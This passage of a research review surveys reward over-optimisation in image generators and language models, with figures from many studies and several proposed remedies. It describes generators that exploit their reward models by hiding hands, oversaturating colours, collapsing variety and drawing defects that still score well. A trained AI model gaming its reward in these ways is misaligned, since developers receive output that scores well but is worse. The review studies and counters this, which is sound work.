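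Kim and Sim tested this comparison in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026). They defined the sharpness of the reward as how far an image's score falls under the worst small change to its pixels. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked sharpness alongside scores from two reward models not used in training, PickScore and ImageReward. As the reward became sharper, the images scored lower on both PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits the adversarial explanation but doesn't prove it, because all these quantities change during training and could be moving together for other reasons.

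### The curve for language models

Measuring the rise and fall of true quality takes a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised the language model's answers against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

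The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

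Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that training may use, the gain grows roughly as

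$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, moving further from the starting model helps. Beyond about $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and further optimisation may make the results worse. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting more data also helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

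They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so that test hardly distinguishes them. The square root had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training it, and they left tests with human preferences to future work. Neither study covers the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

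### What researchers have measured for images

In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with human labels. Three people judged whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. On prompts that asked for a number of objects, PickScore scored a good image above a bad one 73 per cent of the time and ImageReward 66 per cent, where chance would be 50. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 too hard on such rewards, its images became less faithful to the prompt and less realistic. This happened most with the rewards that agreed least with the human labels.

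Later studies follow the curve during training, but their "gold" scores come from other reward models. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a generator on one reward and tracked PickScore, which rose with that reward at first and then levelled off or fell. The generator also began adding people to scenes that didn't call for them, because the reward model tended to score images with people higher. It also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a photograph.

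*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty. It combined three other reward models into a gold score, set to 1.00 for the base model. Training on GenEval raised accuracy from 63 to 94 per cent but lowered the gold score to 0.84. Training on text rendering raised accuracy from 58 to 94 per cent but lowered the gold score to 0.88.

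Training on PickScore raised the gold score to 1.16, but the generator produced distorted bodies and nearly the same face whatever the starting noise. The gold score didn't reflect these defects, probably because its three reward models were trained on much the same kind of human choices as PickScore and each scores one image at a time. A rise in other preference rewards is therefore weak evidence that a generator hasn't hacked the reward it was trained on.

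These studies show that image generators can improve and then get worse as reward training continues, just as language models can. None of the studies fits a formula to predict where quality peaks or tracks human judgements throughout training, so developers can't use the language-model results to work out how much training is safe.

### Penalties and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the images get worse. The proxy score keeps rising after that point, so the developer has to keep checking the images some other way. Stopping too early gives up some of the real improvement.

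A KL penalty may do little more than this. Gao and colleagues found that, with or without a penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Runs with a penalty took longer to reach a given reward but showed similar hacking once they reached it. The paper recommends training on several rewards at once.

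In the Flow-GRPO experiments, by contrast, a penalty protected image quality at the same GenEval accuracy. One reason a penalty might sometimes help is that the closed-form optimum preserves the base model's proportions among images with equal scores. GenEval gives full marks to four clocks on any background, so a generator can keep its detailed backgrounds without losing reward. The penalty is much less useful against a defect that raises the score, like the fused hands in the table.

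Penalties also slow learning. He et al. trained a generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. The base model got this right 1 per cent of the time. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy was 28 per cent without a penalty and 9 per cent with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for measuring distance with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a model makes rare outputs common. If a kind of image goes from 1 per cent of the output to all of it, the KL divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6, while the chi-squared divergence is 99. They proved that a chi-squared penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, provided the proxy correlates with it well enough and the penalty is suitably strong. The penalty worked better than KL in many of their tests. These covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar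 control and language models, but not image generators.

### Restraining only the doubtful scores

A reward model scores some images accurately, so penalizing every image is partly unnecessary. Kim and colleagues tried to discount the scores that looked least reliable. For the prompt "two dogs", their method also scores the image against "three dogs" and "three cats". If those scores are nearly as high, the reward model evidently can't distinguish the prompts, so the method lowers the reward. It also subtracts a penalty when several reward models disagree. When people compared how well images matched their prompts, they chose images from generators trained this way about twice as often as images from generators trained on the ordinary rewards.

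GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10 per cent of images whose training rewards are most uncertain. To measure uncertainty, it compares each image's rank within its batch on the training reward with its rank on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on the training reward but only 40 per cent on the others gets an uncertainty of 0.55. GARDO also periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with the current generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back further improvement.

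The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. The training did not use HPSv3. Variety measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

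GARDO learned as fast as GRPO run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 score was still below the base model's. He et al. also report gains on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, which are less convincing because GARDO uses both scorers to decide which images to penalise. The method depends on the scorers making different mistakes. If they all overrate images with the same defect, their scores agree and GARDO doesn't penalise those images. Replacing the base model in the penalty also removes the fixed limit on how far the generator can eventually drift.

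Kim and Sim's remedy is for methods that follow the reward's gradient. Before computing the gradient, it slightly changes the image and the generator's weights in the directions that lower the score fastest. Scores that depend on an exact pattern of pixels drop sharply under this change, but it should have little effect on scores that reflect something visible. The reward model doesn't need retraining.

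Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with AlignProp, a method similar to DRaFT. Ordinary training lowered the PickScore of its images from 20.55 to 20.21, while the smoothed version raised it to 21.53. The smoothed version also scored higher on the reward it was trained on. With ReFL on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after ordinary training and 22.41 after smoothed training, so there was hardly any damage to prevent. Seventeen people preferred the look of the smoothed versions in 57 to 65 per cent of comparisons, but Kim and Sim say the study was too small to settle the matter. Smoothing can't correct a reward model that is wrong over a wide range of images, such as one that always overrates vivid colours.

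### Repairing the limit on each update

GRPO-Guard deals with a fault in the training algorithm instead. GRPO's clipping is supposed to limit how far the ratio $\rho$ between a denoising step's new and old probabilities can rise. In flow matching,

$$\log \rho = -\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta} \;-\; \frac{\delta \cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the predicted centre of the next image, $z$ is the random noise the sampler added, $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise and $\Delta$ is the step size. The second term is as likely to be positive as negative, but the first is never positive. The typical ratio is therefore below 1, and good steps seldom reach the upper limit. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that in Flow-GRPO none of them did, so nothing restrained the updates that were raising the score.

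*GRPO-Guard* removes the first term and rescales the second, so that one limit works at every noise level. It also evens out the influence of the denoising steps, which had differed about twentyfold. On written text, accuracy was 93 per cent instead of 94, and the gold score was 0.99 instead of 0.88. On GenEval, the gold score improved only from 0.84 to 0.89, still well below the base model's. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each task clearly preferred the new method's image quality. In the paper's supplement, the new method still reached the higher gold score when both methods had a KL penalty.

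The paper acknowledges that the method can't eliminate reward hacking that comes from the reward model's own limitations. The method makes each update more careful, but the updates still push the image model towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

### Loss of variety

Tuned generators often produce nearly the same picture every time, and many researchers count this as reward hacking. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proved that without any penalty, the generator with the highest average reward makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. This holds for every reward, even a perfect one. If one picture of a fox is slightly better than all others, showing it every time gives the highest average. A better reward model therefore wouldn't fix the loss of variety, which is a separate problem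 from a faulty reward.

The proof assumes that one image scores highest. On GenEval, many images tie, so the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others, yet variety still fell from 21.8 to 15.6 in He and colleagues' experiment. Training seems to settle on whichever successful images it finds first. This matters a lot to someone who asks for four versions to choose from, though it may not matter to someone who wants only one.

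Jena and colleagues measured how much variety the images lose as reward rises. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT, using KL weights from 0.1 to 50, and made 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts. For each remedy, they plotted reward against variety as a curve from the base model to the fully tuned generator. Each KL weight required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours, and the best weight for one model didn't suit the other. SDXL did well at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting.

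Their own method needs no retraining. It uses the base model's predictions for the early denoising steps and gradually switches to the tuned model's. The early steps determine the layout, so the images keep the base model's range of poses and backgrounds, and the later steps add the finish that people prefer. In their plots, the method generally gave more variety for the same reward than a KL penalty or scaling down the changes made in training. The 36 participants in a study found its images more varied and better looking than the fully tuned model's, and about as faithful to the prompt.

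GARDO instead encourages variety during training. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in the group, so a good image has more influence on training if it's unlike the others. Below-average images get no bonus, because otherwise the generator could gain by making strange ones. On GenEval, this step raised variety from 20.0 to 25.0, above the base model's 21.8.

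*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes changing the objective by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones. If one picture scored 0.9 and another 0.6, the model would make the first 1.5 times as often as the second. Training would then no longer need a KL penalty to prevent collapse, and could use one only to keep the model close to its starting point. But a defective picture that scored 0.9 would appear as often as a good one with the same score.

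## Artefacts that reward models fail to notice

Training on a reward reduces a defect only if the reward model tends to give defective images lower scores. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues found that widely used reward models often fail to score such images lower. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator rather than a diffusion model.

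### Different habits, the same defects

Hong and colleagues trained the generator for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPSv2, the preference reward; Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check for the things named in the prompt; a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPSv2 and the detector.

Each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPSv2 raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for matching the prompt, while training on the detector or the alignment scorer did the opposite. With HPSv2 as the reward, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

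The rewards also produced recognisable styles. HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and striking colours that became oversaturated and unrealistic. The detector and the alignment scorer led to bare scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training steadier, but the colours stayed too strong.

Under all four rewards, the generator drew duplicated limbs, impossibly bent tennis rackets and merged bodies, including a person with a bear's head. Training probably didn't cause most of these defects, and the rewards seem to have left them roughly as they were. Janus-Pro came second to last of 14 models in the artefact benchmark by Wang, Hu and colleagues, where only 22 per cent of its pictures of people passed the anatomy check. On EvalAlign, an automated test of whether images look true to life, Hong and colleagues report a score of 0.764 for the smaller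 Janus-Pro before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after it.

Some evidence suggests that training made the larger Janus-Pro's images worse. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images, the model's realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with HPSv2 as the reward and to 0.52 with the detector. It rose slightly with the other two rewards, and the smaller model's realism score rose with all four.

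Reward models should miss the same defects in images from diffusion models, because they score only the finished image, though the speed of training and the mix of defects may differ. The survey by Liu, He and Li also describes research showing a problem specific to diffusion training. If the sampler used for GRPO adds too much noise, traces of it remain in the image, and a reward model may mistake them for fine texture.

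Ordinary rewards also seem to do little about defects in images from FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model. Li, Gao and colleagues tuned the model using Flow-GRPO with one score per image. According to HumanRefiner, a separate detector of body defects, the share of defect-free images rose only from 42.2 to 44.5 per cent. People preferred the tuned model's images over those of the base model 42 per cent of the time.

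### Clean and defective pairs

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test the reward models directly. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one clean and the other defective. A reward model received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
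|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Alignment scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

A scorer guessing at random on 202 pairs would usually get between 43 and 57 per cent right, so HPSv2 did no better than chance. The aesthetic score did slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the defective images tended to be more elaborate.

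Most of the detector's 58 per cent accuracy comes from half points for ties. It gave both images the same score in 71 per cent of pairs, since it still recognises a chair with a bent leg as a chair. When the scores differed, it scored the clean image higher in 46 of 59 pairs, or 78 per cent. In GRPO, two images with equal scores get equal advantages, so the detector usually doesn't discourage defects, though it rarely rewards them. ImageReward is more accurate, but it scored the defective image higher in 62 pairs, nearly five times as many as the detector.

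Some of these errors may come from other differences between the images in a pair, such as composition, colour or how well they match the prompt. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the alignment scorer gave the defective image 1.0 and the clean one 0.60, possibly because the clean image matched the prompt less well.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang found even worse results in 2024. On 4,180 generated images of people, HPSv2 and ImageReward both tended to score images with body defects above clean ones. But that test compared images from different prompts, which preference rewards aren't trained to do.

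### Asking a model whether it sees artefacts

The last row of the table is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. ArtifactReward shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and asks whether it contains artefacts. The score is the probability of the answer "no", compared with "yes":

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

An automatic procedure rewrites the question using about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. It starts with a one-line question, collects images that the model gets wrong, has a language model suggest why, and tries new wordings. The best wordings go through to the next round. The final prompt tells the model to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper doesn't mention keeping any of the 202 pairs separate from this tuning, so accuracy on new images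 may be below 80 per cent.

Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict probably helps a lot. *ArtifactLens* reports that when researchers simply asked the same model for a verdict, it caught about 1 per cent of images with human-body defects. A model that nearly always answers "no" can still give that answer a slightly lower probability when a hand is wrong, and GRPO can learn from the difference.

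Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised the smaller generator's realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. The larger generator's realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, above its score of 0.55 before any training.

These gains don't show how many defects disappeared. GPT-4o gave the realism ratings, and in the *ArtifactLens* tests it detected only 14 per cent of images with human-body defects when given a plain instruction. Some of the improvement may come from calmer colours. The smaller generator's EvalAlign score, which measures defects more directly, also rose, from 0.76 to 0.93. But a vision-language model produces that score too, and the paper reports no human ratings of the trained generators.

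### Whether a generator could exploit the remedy

ArtifactReward is also a proxy, so a generator could learn to exploit it. It doesn't use the image's prompt, so a picture of an empty field could score very well whatever the user asked for. Hong and colleagues always combined it with another reward, which makes such exploitation less likely.

A generator could also hide whatever it draws badly, as some already do with hands. Wang, Hu and colleagues warn that a detector trained on too few well-drawn hands may learn to treat every visible hand as a defect, so they added extra pictures of correct hands. A detector without that correction would reward a generator even more for hiding hands.

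The instruction to ignore deliberate styles can also let defects go unnoticed, because a deformed hand may be mistaken for part of a cartoon's style. Reward-trained generators already tend to drift towards cartoons and anime. Hong and colleagues don't report testing for any of these problems.

A more capable judge wouldn't necessarily be safer. In the *SalArt-VQA* tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99 per cent of images with obvious defects, but it correctly located and identified the defect in only about 54 per cent of the defective images. It also flagged half of the real photographs, so training on its verdicts would often penalise good pictures. GPT-5.4 cleared every real photograph but flagged only 5 per cent of the defective images, so training on its verdicts would leave most defects unpenalised.

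### Showing the generator where the defect is

A single score doesn't show which part of an image is wrong. *DiffDoctor* (2025) instead uses a detector to mark defective pixels and trains a diffusion model to avoid producing them. The paper reports fewer artefacts, but its detector can't recognise objects that break physical laws or contradict common knowledge.

Li, Gao and colleagues trained a detector to draw boxes around defects. They start with an ordinary image score $R$, such as ImageReward's, and subtract a penalty near each box:

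$$R(h,w) = R - \lambda\, M(h,w)$$

Here $h$ and $w$ give a position in the compressed image, $M$ is close to 1 in and around a box and 0 far from it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. GRPO then compares the same position across a group of images.

That comparison makes sense only if the position shows the same thing in every image. With the usual sampler, the same position might show a hand in one image and a wall in another. All images in a group therefore share the same denoising path until $t=0.3$, and random noise enters only after that. Matching parts of the images then differed in position by about 2 pixels on average, down from more than 15. Sharing a layout should also make it harder for an image to beat the others in its group by hiding a hand.

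HumanRefiner detected no defects in 74.8 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's images after tuning with this method, up from 42.2 per cent before. People preferred the tuned model's image in 82.5 per cent of 300 pairs. These figures are more convincing than the paper's own benchmark results, because its benchmark scores for the untuned FLUX.1-dev match those published with *MagicMirror* to two decimal places, although the paper describes a different detector and different prompts.

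Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Where, What, Why, and Importance*, 2026) had people draw boxes around defects in 30,096 images from four recent generators, including FLUX.2-dev. About 59 per cent of the images had at least one artefact, and only 25 per cent had neither an artefact nor a prompt mismatch. The researchers then trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward alone. Its images began to look more like illustration and anime, and a separate model's estimated probability that they were real photographs fell from 0.211 to 0.149. When the reward also included penalties for boxed defects, the estimate rose to 0.228.

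However, people often disagree about where the defects are. When 16 new annotators relabelled the test images, their artefact boxes matched the original ones poorly, with an F1 score of 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement). A reward that penalises particular regions therefore relies on labels that people disagree about.

Li, Shi and colleagues changed the training pairs instead. They copied generated pictures of people with correct anatomy and spoiled one part of each copy, such as a hand or a face. Annotators kept about 10,000 pairs in which the rest of the picture had hardly changed, so anatomy was the main reason to prefer one image over the other.

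They then trained FLUX.1-dev with DPO separately on ordinary pairs and on an equal number of spoiled pairs. Ordinary pairs reduced the share of images with anatomical errors only from 41.7 to 41.5 per cent, while spoiled pairs reduced it to 29.3 per cent. Since the generator and training method were the same, this suggests that ordinary pairs contain too little information about anatomy. Ordinary pairs helped more on the older SDXL, where they reduced the share from 87.3 to 82.3 per cent, while spoiled pairs reduced it to 77.5 per cent.

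Fixing anatomy this way initially made the images worse overall, and FLUX.1-dev's HPSv3 score fell from 10.31 to 9.68. The researchers then gave the spoiled region more weight and stopped rewarding the generator for separating the two images beyond a set amount. Errors fell slightly further, to 28.9 per cent, and the HPSv3 score recovered to 10.36. Gemini 3 Pro judged the errors, but human raters also found fewer after training.

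### When a defect does harm

An extra finger usually just looks bad, but defects matter more when people rely on the image for information. An extra finger can change the meaning of a hand sign, and a misdrawn climbing knot could get someone killed. These rewards don't measure such consequences. Zhang and colleagues score the importance of each defect, but the score measures its effect on image quality.

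A reward that penalizes defects can also do harm by treating unusual bodies as mistakes. Wang, Zhang and Zhang define a well-formed figure by its consistency with "typical human anatomy". They exempt missing limbs that the prompt asks for, which a scorer can do only if it sees the prompt. Training on a scorer that doesn't see it could make a generator less likely to draw amputees, even when a user asks for one. None of these studies tested for this.

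Removing defects also makes fake images harder for both people and models to recognise. During the 2024 US presidential election, a fake picture with distorted hands and an extra limb circulated on social media. People could see the defects, but GPT-4o and another vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, found nothing wrong. *Mirage* (2025) reports that such models can recognise AI-generated images when subtle artefacts are present, often better than specialised detectors. *ArtifactLens* acknowledges that better image quality increases the risk from deepfakes.

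## Images that people like but that miss the prompt

An image with no artefacts can still fail to match its prompt, and people may like it anyway. When people choose between two images, they often pick the more attractive one even if the other follows the prompt better. A reward model trained on those choices learns the same bias, and training a generator on that reward can amplify it.

### Attractive images win

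In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of real people. Even among the real photographs, which were about equal in image quality, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found attractive. They did this when asked to judge only image quality, and did it more when asked about aesthetic preference.

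The researchers then edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 photographs and scored the results. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose rating instructions focused more on fidelity.

Raising an image's score from a scorer like this can make the image match the prompt less. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, the noise optimisation method, to raise the HPSv2.1 scores of images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network rated the faces from 0 (least attractive) to 1. Faces generated by PixArt-α averaged 0.15 before optimisation and 0.87 after. HPSv2.1 takes both the prompt and the image as input, yet its score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces stopped matching the prompt.

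User votes also rank generators differently from tests of prompt fidelity. On the website Arena, users write a prompt, see images from two unnamed generators and vote for one. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) took 310 long prompts from Arena users, broke each into about 30 yes-or-no questions, and used Gemini 3 Flash to check images from 11 commercial generators against them. Recraft V4 came fourth for fidelity and Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth, but Hunyuan ranked higher on Arena, at 15th to Recraft's 29th.

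The paper calls Arena rank a weak proxy for fidelity, which is a little strong, since the Arena and fidelity rankings of these 11 generators have a rank correlation of about 0.64. The test prompts are about four times as long as typical Arena prompts, so some of the disagreement may come from the prompts' difficulty and not from voters' taste.

### How preference training weakens a scorer

A scorer has to recognise what an image shows before it can check the image against a prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* by giving scorers one image with two captions, one correct and one wrong. Because both captions go with the same image, its beauty can't affect the result. Random guessing would be right half the time.

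On a test of object positions, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. HPSv3 did much better, but still worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model that Su and colleagues say it was built from.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which image people prefer | 56.6% | 66.8% |
| Average of eight caption tests | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| Same objects, different arrangement | 83.4% | 66.9% |
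| Attributes swapped between objects | 95.7% | 72.1% |
| Positions | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| Counting up to ten | 85.9% | 87.2% |

Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, say it is based on the older Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may come from comparing it with the wrong base model. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Su and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's comparisons alone. Its accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 55.3 to 66.3 per cent, but its average on the caption tests fell from 85.4 to 78.4.

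The usual ways of preventing such losses didn't work well. Changing fewer of the model's weights preserved only a little more visual understanding and made it worse at predicting preferences. Averaging the tuned weights with the original ones didn't help. Another version used the model's own probability of answering "yes" when asked whether an image suited the prompt. That version preserved most of the model's visual understanding but predicted preferences about 2 percentage points less accurately.

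The cause seems to be the way preference data pairs images. Split the score into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the image's average score over all prompts, which reflects qualities such as sharpness and lighting, and $m(x,c)$ is the part that depends on the prompt. For a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$, the difference in scores is

$$\big[a(x^w) - a(x^l)\big] + \big[m(x^w,c) - m(x^l,c)\big]$$

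A scorer can often predict the choice from the first bracket alone, so training does little to make it keep checking the content. If a pair instead has one image and two captions, $a(x)$ cancels and only the match to the caption is left.

Su and colleagues added about 37,000 pairs of this second kind, which they call CrossPairs, to ImageReward's comparisons. The average on the caption tests recovered to 85.3 per cent, and accuracy on preferences stayed at 66.3 per cent. But on one test of spatial relations, the new scorer got 74.5 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for the untuned model.

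The difference between the scorers mattered most when training a generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with DiffusionNFT. With the scorer trained only on ordinary pairs, accuracy on GenEval fell from about 46 per cent after 10 rounds to 39 per cent after 50. With the CrossPairs scorer, accuracy reached 61.5 per cent, and the images had the same average aesthetic score. The scorers differed much less when they only picked the best of several finished images, as one would expect if training exploits scoring errors that rarely arise in selection.

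GenEval favours this method because it covers the same counts, colours and positions as the added pairs. But the new scorer also agreed with people more often about whether generated images showed the right action, which the added pairs don't cover. Its accuracy on actions rose from 61.5 to 68.4 per cent.

Preference rewards don't always reduce fidelity to the prompt. In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026), training on PickScore alone raised GenEval accuracy from 63.3 to 69.0 per cent, and training on HPSv2.1 alone raised it to 67.4. Ban, Xie and colleagues found that the effect of training on HPSv3 depended on the generator. On their 310 hard prompts, it lowered the fidelity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.328 to 0.281 but raised that of FLUX.1-dev from 0.446 to 0.468.

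### Rewarding the content directly

Developers can also reward fidelity itself. An object detector covers only part of most prompts, so Ban, Xie and colleagues used a checklist. A language model turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions and notes which ones depend on others. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", it would produce five questions:

- Is there a cat?
- Is the cat red?
- Is there a chair?
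- Is the chair blue?
- Is the cat sitting on the chair?

A vision-language model answers the questions, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. If there is no cat, the questions about its colour and position count as "no", so a picture of an empty blue chair scores 0.4. Without this rule, an image with no cat might get credit for the cat's colour because it contains a red cushion. A generator trained without the rule won 45.8 per cent of comparisons against one trained with it. The vision-language model used in training agreed with a human annotator on 91.9 per cent of 1,810 answers.

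Scoring an image by its share of "yes" answers treats every question as equally important. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a rubric for each prompt, with a weight for each criterion and a description of what each score means. A rubric might give more weight to physical plausibility for a realistic scene and to originality for a fantasy scene. The model then scores two images from 0 to 4 on every criterion and compares the weighted totals. It picked the image that experts preferred in 72 per cent of pairs from the benchmark *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025).

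Content rewards have the opposite weakness. They ignore whatever the prompt leaves out, which usually includes the light, the composition and most of the background. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* that a generator trained only with a checklist reward washed out fine detail and even dropped some of the style and scenery that prompts asked for.

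Adding a preference reward brings back the detail but can produce clutter. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on both rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes it easier for a judge to answer "yes" when asked whether there are toys, but it spoils the picture.

In some experiments, combining rewards seems to lower scores only slightly. *PromptRL* (2026) reports that a generator trained on several rewards scored 0.93 on GenEval, 0.96 on written text and 23.94 on PickScore, while separate generators trained on one reward each scored 0.97, 0.98 and 24.05. But the generators were trained to raise these same measures, so the scores wouldn't reveal a wooden horse that the prompt didn't ask for.

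### The Arena recipe

Ban, Hsu and colleagues dealt with clutter by adding a third reward. Most of them work at Arena Intelligence, which runs Arena, and they had access to about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators. They trained the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B on these votes to produce a preference reward. They then used DiffusionNFT and 10,000 Arena prompts to tune FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters.

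The second reward is a checklist of about 18 questions per prompt, which an ordinary copy of Qwen3.6-27B answers. This copy was not tuned on preferences, so it should still have the visual understanding that such tuning tends to weaken.

The third reward, the constraint reward, penalises things that the user didn't want. Its questions cover explicit exclusions, the background, the style and any prominent additions. But users often welcome additions. The prompt "cat in red moccasins" leaves nearly everything to the generator, while "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" specifies the viewpoint, style and background. A language model therefore labelled 3,140 of the training prompts strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and the constraint reward applies only to the strict ones, a rule called intent gating. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, their judgement of whether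 a prompt was strict matched the model's 89.5 per cent of the time.

The three rewards have different scales, so the researchers subtract each one's average over the batch and divide by its standard deviation. The total is

$$R = z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

where each $z$ is a rescaled reward and $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest.

As a test, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the tuned generator's images with the base model's on 1,000 other Arena prompts, using MMRB2's judging instructions and judging each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 then judged the same images. A win rate of 0.5 means the judge rated the two generators equally good.

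| Rewards used on FLUX.2-dev | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| All three, constraint on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| All three, constraint on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 |

Training on the five million votes alone therefore did not improve the generator. The reward kept rising, but the judge rated the images as less and less faithful to their prompts. Training on faithfulness alone did even worse, and its images lost nearly two thirds of the comparisons. Training on both produced most of the improvement.

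The benefit of the constraint reward is less certain. It added 5 points with Gemini as the judge but almost nothing with GPT-5.4. On 791 prompts from MMRB2, which was not used in training, it raised the win rate only from 0.556 to 0.563. The researchers picked the best of five checkpoints from each run using the same 1,000 prompts, which makes all the figures in the table somewhat too high.

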